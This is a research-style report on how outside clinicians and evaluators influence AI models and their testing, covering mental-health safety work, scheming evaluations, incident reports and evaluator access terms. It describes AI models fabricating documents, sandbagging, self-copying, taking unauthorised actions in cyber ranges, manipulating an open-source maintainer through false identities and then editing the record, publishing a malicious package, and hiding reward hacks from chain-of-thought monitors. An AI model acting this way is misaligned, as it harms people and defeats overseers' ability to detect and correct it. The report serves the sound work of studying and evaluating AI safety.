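When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it was still working on better tests for mental and emotional distress. It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October and published the results on 27 October, along with the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

The company drew on its Global Physician Network, which by then had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. In early September, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) had reported a figure of just over 90 physicians in 30 countries. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from the network contributed to the October work. Each did one or more of four jobs:

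- writing ideal answers to mental-health prompts
- analysing the model's answers
- rating the safety of answers from different models
- giving general advice on OpenAI's approach

OpenAI drafted its own guides, which it calls taxonomies, to describe the features of a sensitive conversation and the answers OpenAI does and doesn't want. Outside experts reviewed these guides before OpenAI trained the model and changed the product around it. OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained on the clinicians' ideal answers or used them only for testing. But its *Model Release Notes* state that it trained the October version to detect and respond to distress, with guidance from mental health experts. This makes it one of the better documented cases of outsiders influencing a model's weights.

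In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a frightened user says planes are stealing their thoughts. The model replies that no aircraft can do that, offers breathing and grounding exercises, and suggests contacting a professional, a friend or a crisis line. Good clinicians could disagree about whether the model should contradict the belief so directly.

On the day it published the results, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. It extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and added a section on respecting users' ties to other people. The new section has the highest level of authority, so a business that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models can't override it.

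### What the measurements compare

OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

| Subject | Drop in undesired answers from GPT-4o to the new GPT-5, as rated by clinicians | Answers meeting OpenAI's standard in an automated test, August and October GPT-5 | Estimated drop in substandard answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (677 responses) | 27%, then 92% | 65% |
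| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (630 responses) | 77%, then 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 responses) | 50%, then 97% | About 80% |

The clinicians rated 1,814 responses in all. Both they and the automated grader assessed difficult conversations, so these failure rates don't apply to ordinary chats.

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model that differs in many other ways. The 39% to 52% drop they found reflects every relevant change between the two, so some of the gain may have come before the October training. The automated test is better evidence of what the update did because it compares two versions of GPT-5 released seven weeks apart, though OpenAI's own software graded it using the company's taxonomy.

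The results for psychosis are hard to reconcile. In the software's grading, the new model failed 8% of the time and the August version 73%. If the clinicians also failed the new model 8% of the time, a 39% drop from GPT-4o would mean that GPT-4o failed only about 13% of the time. GPT-5 could have started out that much worse than GPT-4o, but it is at least as likely that the clinicians saw different conversations, applied a different standard, or rejected answers that the software passed.

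The estimates for real use also reflect changes outside the model. By the time OpenAI published the results, it was sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, reminding users to take breaks in long sessions and offering wider access to crisis hotlines. It attributes the 65% drop for suicide and self-harm to the new model and additional safeguards together.

The work also led OpenAI to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests it runs on later models before release.

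### When the experts disagree

OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Two reviewers approving answers at random would agree 50% of the time if each approved half of them, and 68% of the time if each approved 80%. How far the clinicians' agreement exceeded chance therefore depends on what share of answers they approved.

Suppose the true figure is 74%, and that it describes two clinicians picked at random. Two very different situations could produce it.

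In the first case, clinicians split about 85 to 15 on every answer, so one clinician's rating would differ from the majority view about 15% of the time. OpenAI could reduce this to less than 3% by asking five clinicians about each answer and following the majority.

In the second case, clinicians agree completely on 48% of the answers and split evenly on the other 52%. Collecting more ratings wouldn't settle the disputed answers because neither side has a majority, so the verdict would depend on who happened to be on the panel.

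When clinicians split evenly between two answers, a reward model learns to give both about the same score. A small bias elsewhere in the reward, such as one toward longer or warmer replies, can then determine which answer the main model learns to give. The developer could train only on cases where clinicians agree, but that would leave out many of the hardest conversations. It could also choose a rule for the disputed cases and explain the choice publicly.

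Disagreement also limits what the automated scores can show. A score of 92% means the software rated 92% of answers as consistent with OpenAI's taxonomy, but a psychiatrist who disagrees with part of the taxonomy might approve far fewer.

### Anthropic and the suicide-prevention groups

Anthropic's accounts differ on what ThroughLine, the crisis-support company, has contributed. In August 2025 Anthropic said it passed ThroughLine's insights to the team that trains Claude. In a post after Claude Opus 4.5 launched that November, it said its in-house experts advised on Claude's behaviour during reinforcement learning, and that it had built ThroughLine's best practices into the product. Both accounts can be true, but in the later one Anthropic doesn't credit ThroughLine with changing Claude's weights.

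ThroughLine's part in the product is easier to see. When a classifier on claude.ai flags signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, a banner appears with helplines from ThroughLine's network, which covers more than 170 countries. ThroughLine also provides local helplines for ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

Anthropic has also begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is gathering advice from clinicians, researchers and people who have struggled with suicidal thoughts. Anthropic said the advice would inform Claude's training, product features and tests, but it had no specific change to report yet.

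Anthropic's own tests show that judging single answers is not enough. When one message clearly signalled a risk of suicide or self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time, and the older Opus 4.1 did so 97.2% of the time. In longer conversations, the gap widened to 86% for Opus 4.5 and 56% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic also had the models continue real conversations in which older versions of Claude had sometimes responded badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests, so it wasn't just avoiding the subject. Anthropic ran these tests without the system prompt, which suggests that the gains came from training, but it doesn't attribute them to any outside adviser.

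Clinicians and users may want different things from a model. In a test of whether Claude could stop flattering a user partway through a conversation, the small Haiku 4.5 stopped 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the pushback in Opus. A psychiatrist treating someone with delusions might have preferred Haiku's bluntness.

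### Rules for teenagers

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. It committed to putting teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encouraging offline relationships and trusted help, neither talking down to teenagers nor treating them as adults, and setting clear expectations. Its models should take extra care with subjects such as disordered eating, romantic roleplay and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

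The American Psychological Association (APA), the leading US organisation for psychologists, reviewed an early draft. OpenAI says the APA offered important insights "for the long term" but doesn't identify anything it changed in response. In the announcement, the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, called for precautions suited to young people's development and for close adult supervision, but he didn't say whether the principles were good enough.

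In March 2026, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on media and technology, and the research group everyone.ai helped OpenAI write safety policies for other developers whose products teenagers use. They advised on which content to cover, how to structure the text and how to handle borderline cases, according to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). The policies are prompts for an open-weight model that classifies content. Developers can use them without training a model, so the advice could affect many products.

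On 6 August 2026, OpenAI announced wider work with the APA, including resources for parents and school psychologists (*Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI*, 2026). Twelve days later it launched a separate version of ChatGPT based on the teenage principles. OpenAI automatically moves users into this version if it estimates that they are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The accompanying update to the Model Spec tells the model not to use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI credits developmental science and expert guidance for the principles in general, but does not say who proposed the stricter rules.

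On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values, as set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports changes including new guidance on context and human oversight and the removal of most detailed advice on style. It mentions no change to the teenage principles, so they may have survived intact, though OpenAI could have moved or reworded them.

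The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the old and new versions similar in practice, but regretted that OpenAI had cut material on kindness and loving humanity as if it were only about style. Tone can be a large part of a good answer for someone in distress. Changes to the text may also take time to reach users. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

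### Experts who help set the standard and grade the result

The clinicians who rated OpenAI's October 2025 model belonged to the network that had helped shape the standard for a good answer, though OpenAI calls them independent. The same person could both write ideal answers and rate the model's. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept writers and raters separate, or whether it hid which model had written each answer. Its November 2025 post on external testing lists the network as an advisory group, separate from its third-party assessments.

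The ratings are still useful, because a psychiatrist who helped define a good answer should be able to recognise one. But the ratings can't reveal a mistake in that definition. If the panel wrongly believed that every reply should include a helpline number, the model would learn to add one and the raters would approve, even if the number made some people stop talking. Clinicians from outside the network might object. A study of what users did after the conversation would be an even better check, but OpenAI's results cover only the answers.

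OpenAI reported only internal tests for its next major update. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes a model writes about earlier signs of danger so that ChatGPT can consider them in later conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists from the network advised on when to write a note and how long to use it. OpenAI also retrained ChatGPT to use this context and to notice warning signs that build up within a conversation. Safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in ones about harming others, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a false note could make ChatGPT treat an innocent question as a warning sign.

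The new under-18 tests in OpenAI's system cards are also OpenAI's own. Outsiders can test the current product, ideally with different clinicians, long conversations and ordinary accounts, including teenagers' accounts. They would struggle to repeat the October 2025 comparison, because OpenAI replaced the August version of GPT-5 that month and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. An outside test can therefore measure how often ChatGPT fails now, but not how much the clinicians improved it.

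Some of the missing records could still come out in court. OpenAI has reported that a court grouped several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. The lawyers could ask OpenAI for its earlier test results and for records of what it changed on the clinicians' advice.

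## Outside tests for deception and unauthorised action

Testers can't detect a successful deception just by reading the model's answer, because it reads like an honest one. They therefore put the model in an invented situation where lying, hiding information or exceeding its instructions would help it reach a goal. They then compare what it did with what it told people. If the developer allows it, they also read the model's chain of thought.

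The results of these tests are hard to use in training. If testers catch a model misbehaving less often after extra training, it may have improved, or it may have become harder to catch.

### Apollo Research and the early Claude Opus 4

Before launching Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Anthropic published Apollo's summary in the model's system card. Apollo used system prompts that encouraged strategic reasoning, and most of them told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost".

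Under those instructions, the snapshot engaged in more strategic deception than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. When it learned that a high score would lead to its withdrawal, it could deliberately score low. It sometimes kept up a deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions.

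Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even inside the company, because it schemed so often when deception was useful. Apollo didn't think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it was worse at sabotaging other AI models than two earlier versions of Claude.

Anthropic's staff had seen much the same behaviour and attributed most of it to a broader fault in early snapshots, which would obey almost any system prompt, however harmful. For example, when a prompt cast the model as a shopping assistant for the dark web, it looked for a seller of weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic investigated and found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts.

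Anthropic restored the omitted dataset, but it doesn't believe the omission was the only cause, and it had to change its fine-tuning in several other ways. In one test, Anthropic asked Claude to run a medical app that sold sham products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, but the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models had.

Some related faults remained in the released model. Once Opus 4 believed that it had begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would usually continue copying. Anthropic's ordinary training had done little to discourage this, and the company added specific training against it so late that the released model still largely behaved that way.

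Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the finished Opus 4, and relied on its own tests of similar scenarios to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like other released models. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found it strange that the company had not hired Apollo again after such a severe warning. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a LessWrong post, gives a better reason for a second test. The snapshot's obedience to harmful prompts was so conspicuous that it may have hidden subtler faults from Apollo. Apollo could have looked for them in a retest after Anthropic had dealt with the obedience.

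Apollo deserves little credit for the fix. Anthropic doesn't say that Apollo's findings led to the retraining, or which of them noticed the problem first. Apollo could see that the model behaved badly, but finding the missing dataset required access to Anthropic's training records. Even without Apollo's findings, Anthropic would probably not have released an early snapshot this faulty.

Apollo compared the snapshot with other frontier models and showed that it was unusually bad. Apollo also recorded a clear recommendation. Either the comparison or the recommendation could have made the repair more urgent, and Anthropic described the increase over its previous model as highly concerning.

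### Training a model not to scheme

Apollo's influence on training is much clearer in an experiment it ran with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), Apollo built training environments and led the evaluations and analysis, while OpenAI did most of the training.

The two teams measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. For instance, if an agent broke a customer's database and left that out of its progress report, the omission would count.

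OpenAI then trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models with a method called deliberative alignment. It wrote a short set of principles, taught them to the models, and had the models read and reason about them before acting. The main principles tell the model to:

- take no covert actions and avoid strategic deception, whether direct or indirect
- report any breach of that rule
- assume that a doubtful case is a breach
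- refuse to act, and alert someone, if it cannot comply

Other principles require the models to share their reasoning with people and to reject excuses such as the greater good. After training, the models quoted and applied the principles in their chains of thought.

To test whether the training carried over to new situations, the teams used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these using different methods, so they did not closely resemble the training exercises. OpenAI also ran an internal test on typical ChatGPT conversations, in which a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't.

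| Test | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in typical ChatGPT conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, but deception in typical conversations only halved. OpenAI warns against comparing the two results directly because it measured them differently. It also doesn't fully understand why the reductions differ.

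Evaluation awareness may explain part of the improvement. A model took more covert actions when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from its chain of thought, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning. The anti-scheming training also made the models more likely to recognise a test, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model doesn't think it is being tested.

If awareness of being tested were the only reason o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%, the model would have had to recognise a test, and behave better because of it, in about 97% of the cases where it used to act covertly. This seems unlikely, but it is possible because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

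Apollo therefore helped change the weights of two models, and OpenAI published measurements from before and after the training. But these were experimental versions, and OpenAI doesn't report releasing them. Apollo also led the evaluation of training it had helped build, much as OpenAI's clinicians rated answers against a standard they had helped set. The separately built test environments reduce that problem.

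### UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5

UK AISI came across deception during a test of hacking skills, whereas Apollo had been looking for it. In July 2026, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers to measure what the models could do without them.

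On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within about an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
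| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

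Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in about one in five runs, but that rate doesn't show how often it would do so in ordinary use. One agent left public messages telling others how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent. UK AISI had also made some of the tasks harder by mistake, which led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. It had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because it assumed models with safety training wouldn't need telling.

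The mistakes don't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because in some runs an agent had all the instructions it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside it. UK AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

### What changed after the incident

UK AISI changed its own tests first. It began adding tighter network controls to its cyber ranges, monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

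Anthropic said that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, Ticong reported. The company paused some outside hacking evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. Those measures make an incident less likely or easier to stop, but they don't change the model's weights.

The evidence about training comes from Anthropic's investigation of four other incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking tests built by another evaluation partner. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

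Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic made the evidence clearer and reran parts of the test, but the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

Anthropic then built a simulation with features of the PyPI case, including a task that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer models Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 did so in roughly 30%. Ticong's article presents these figures alongside UK AISI's findings, but Anthropic excluded the UK AISI incident from this investigation and planned to assess it separately. The drop is encouraging evidence about a similar fault, but the simulation did not retest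 what UK AISI found.

The result is also hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might hold back on the real internet, or they might convince themselves, as Mythos 5 did, that it was another simulation.

Training changed between the models. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but it thinks updated reinforcement learning and alignment exercises explain the improvement. In support, it found that adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training.

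Both training and containment changed, but only the changes to containment and monitoring have a documented link to UK AISI's discovery. Anthropic doesn't credit the institute with the new training exercises. It released Mythos 5.1 five weeks after UK AISI reported its discovery, and much of the training may already have been finished when the institute made that report.

The incidents may have more influence on later models. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training exercises that reward bad behaviour. It has also added the misconfigured hacking task to its pre-release tests, which had not revealed such a serious fault in Mythos 5.

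Anthropic's first search for incidents missed one, which the company found only while gathering transcripts for METR's outside review. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

While testing Mythos 5.1, an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

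### Why training may teach concealment

When a developer trains against the behaviour that reviewers report, it may end up with a model that hides the behaviour better. The argument runs as follows:

1. Reviewers and automated graders notice some of a model's misbehaviour and miss the rest.
2. The developer trains the model to do less of what they notice.
3. The model can meet that demand by misbehaving less, or by misbehaving in ways they miss.
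4. Training sometimes produces the hidden misbehaviour.
5. If the developer repeats the original tests, both kinds of model pass.

So a better score on those tests can't establish that the model is safer. The model could even be more dangerous, because the reviewers have lost the signs they used to rely on.

OpenAI accepts this reasoning and compares such a model to a person who, after being punished for cheating, takes more care not to get caught. The comparison can suggest that the model intends to hide its cheating, but training could have the same effect on a model with no such plan. If training penalises answers that mention a shortcut but not answers that take it without mentioning it, the answers that don't mention it become more common.

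Reviewers sometimes miss misbehaviour. The unauthorised actions in UK AISI's tests began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. Whether the developer then trains only against visible misbehaviour depends on how it fixes the problem. Claude Opus 4 had been obeying harmful prompts openly, and the dataset that Anthropic restored addressed that obedience directly, so the concern is weaker in that case. It is stronger when the developer penalises a model each time a monitor catches it.

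Both kinds of model would pass the original tests, but a new test might separate them. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic tried this with Mythos 5 and found weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. The method is promising, but reviewers can't yet rely on it to expose a model that hides its misbehaviour.

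That leaves the claim that training really does produce concealment, which researchers can test by experiment.

### Google's training run

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes such a test, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The test concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut without properly doing the task. For example, a coding model might alter the test that checks its program instead of fixing the program.

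Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the model's use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, so anyone monitoring only those words would have thought the problem was going away.

In fact, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Combining these figures gives a rough idea of what happened for every 100 hacks at the start of the run:

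| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks the model didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, silent hacks became about four times as common, while hacks the model mentioned fell by only a tenth. The estimate is rough because Google may have counted hacks differently for the two figures.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring no longer had access to the model's thoughts, and the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate. This makes it much more likely that the decline was caused by pressure on the reasoning and not just by further training.

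The result strongly supports the claim that training can remove the evidence of a fault without removing the fault. It is weaker evidence about outside reviews, because the experiment trained on the model's reasoning, whereas a developer responding to a reviewer's report may train only on the model's actions. The run was also small, and taking shortcuts on a task is a simpler fault than scheming against a developer.

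### How developers try to avoid it

One response is to train the model on principles instead of penalising it each time someone catches it misbehaving. OpenAI took this approach in its work with Apollo, hoping the model would apply the principles in situations its training had not covered. The low rates of covert action in unfamiliar environments suggest this partly worked. But the model also became better at recognising tests, and quoting a principle doesn't prove that the principle guides its behaviour.

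Developers can also keep some tests out of training, as Anthropic did with its test of biased reasoning. Outside reviewers are well placed to help because they can give developers some of their scenarios for training and keep the rest secret for a retest.

Other outsiders measure these faults without working on a particular fix. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a reward-hacking benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that supplied jailbreaks for Reflection's Beam. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, and several other developers' models cheated more than 10% of the time. Outsiders can use such a benchmark to compare developers, as long as the developers don't train on its scenarios.

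The most direct response to Google's experiment is to leave the model's written reasoning alone. According to the report's text, as quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, and instead uses what they find to fix the training exercises. If a monitor catches a model tampering with a test, engineers can make the test tamper-proof without teaching the model to stop mentioning the tampering.

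Developers have found this rule difficult to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes. It was at least the second such accident at the company. OpenAI warns that even without direct pressure, a model's thoughts about oversight may stop appearing in its written reasoning as training continues.

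A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor even when the model has not been penalised for what its reasoning contains. Anthropic tested a new monitor on the transcript of Mythos 5's PyPI attack, and the monitor missed the attack. Mythos 5 had written so many times that its environment was simulated, and this led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Reviewers therefore need to check a model's actions as well as its reasoning.

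*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a LessWrong digest of research from July 2025, describes verbalization fine-tuning, which trains a model to state in its reasoning when it is exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The method cut undetected exploitation from 88% to 6%. The model may still exploit the flaw, but its developer is much more likely to find out.

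## Who gets access, for how long, and who may publish

A model that has learned to hide a fault can pass the same tests as one whose fault has been removed. Reviewers may be able to tell them apart by comparing checkpoints or reading the training records, but only if the developer gives them access. The developer also decides how long they have and, under many contracts, whether they can publish what they find.

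### What each kind of access can show

Suppose a model refuses to help someone make a toxin, and a reviewer wants to know what part safety training played.

| Access | What the reviewer can learn |
|---|---|
| Public interface | How often the finished product refuses, with the model and its filters working together |
| Helpful-only model | How much help the model could give if it didn't refuse |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model wrote that the request was dangerous, or that it was probably in a test |
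| Checkpoints | At what stage of training the model began to refuse |
| Training data and rewards | Which examples and scores taught it to refuse, and whether any came from an outsider |
| Staff | Why the company made the change, and whether it had already planned it before a review |

Developers can grant different kinds of access separately. For example, a biologist may get a helpful-only model without seeing any training data. A reviewer would need checkpoints, training records or frank conversations with staff to find out whether an outsider influenced the training. A reviewer with only the public interface often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model's weights or from a classifier.

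An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts and read answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this leaves auditors guessing which inputs will make a model fail. With white-box access, they can use the model's weights and internal activity to guide the search, or fine-tune a copy to see how easily a suppressed ability comes back. The paper also argues that auditors should see code, documentation, training data and internal test results. It suggests that developers could protect their secrets by having auditors work through a restricted interface or on company premises.

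Some faults are much easier to understand from the training process than from the finished model. In earlier joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for. Someone testing only the final model might notice the preference, but not that training had strengthened it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has also reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users.

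Reviewers can use documents and interviews with staff to clarify what test results leave unclear. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark every conclusion that relied on private evidence, so readers could see where they had to take its word.

Even broad access is of limited use if reviewers have too little time. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the transcripts they had received and got a more complete set only on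 the last visit.

The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Developers and evaluators have not yet agreed on how much access is enough. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Evaluators have proposed some of their own, which developers are not legally required to follow. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter, also in September, calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from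 retaliation. In October, METR proposed that evaluators running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations.

### OpenAI's contract terms

A reviewer's independence depends on who chooses the reviewer, who pays, who sets the scope of the work, and who can block publication.

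In November 2025, OpenAI published illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. OpenAI chooses the testers and controls what they can use, but independent laboratories can apply their own methods. It offers to pay every tester, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a tester that hopes for more work still has a reason not to embarrass OpenAI.

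The publication terms give OpenAI much more control. Testers may use their work for non-commercial research and publication only if they first submit it to OpenAI and get written approval. The outputs of any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date are confidential, as is anything a tester discovers by using one. The agreement's terms are also confidential.

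Under these terms, OpenAI could keep a reviewer from publishing evidence that a review had improved a model. Suppose a reviewer finds a fault in a March checkpoint, OpenAI retrains the model, and in June the reviewer finds that the released version no longer has the fault. The reviewer has to publish both results to show the improvement. But OpenAI never released the March checkpoint, so the earlier result stays confidential unless OpenAI agrees to disclose it.

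One of the excerpts ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. By then, OpenAI may have retired the model.

METR has noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of its conclusions. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check the facts, and points to reports it has approved, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1. These approvals show that outsiders can publish under such contracts, but they don't show how often OpenAI has refused permission or how often testers have left something out because they expected a refusal.

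### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October 2026, gives the reviewer much more freedom. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

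On the four tests, the arrangement does well except on who chooses the reviewer:

- **Choice:** Anthropic selected METR.
- **Payment:** METR takes none for its risk assessments, though METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that companies have provided access and tokens (the units in which developers meter use of a model). Its money comes from individual donors, philanthropies and public bodies, including UK AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.
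- **Scope:** Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions.
- **Publication:** Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can publicly challenge them without revealing what it had to remove.

METR's embedded team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic worries about leaks because METR also works with other developers, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal check, when a question is important enough. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

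These exclusions don't include training data or reward records as such, so the team may be able to trace whether an outside finding changed Claude's weights. Publishing the evidence could be harder, because Anthropic lists training information among the things it can't share publicly for commercial reasons.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR is in the highest tier, which adds employee-like access.

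SecureBio, the biosecurity group, is in Anthropic's lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. SecureBio's policy is to publish its own report or statement alongside the company's when disclosure is appropriate, which it says prevents others from taking its findings out of context. In this tier, it needs Anthropic's permission to do that. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

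Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will test Anthropic's Claude models and their safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as intended. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but considers pooled or government funding better. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that the fee may not make it dependent, but it also helps businesses deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in the industry it will be judging.

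Pressure from the evaluators may have helped shape Anthropic's terms. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of the two people said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to working with it.

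### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert their controls, and whether OpenAI would detect it | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to |
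| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first assessment covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | It can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
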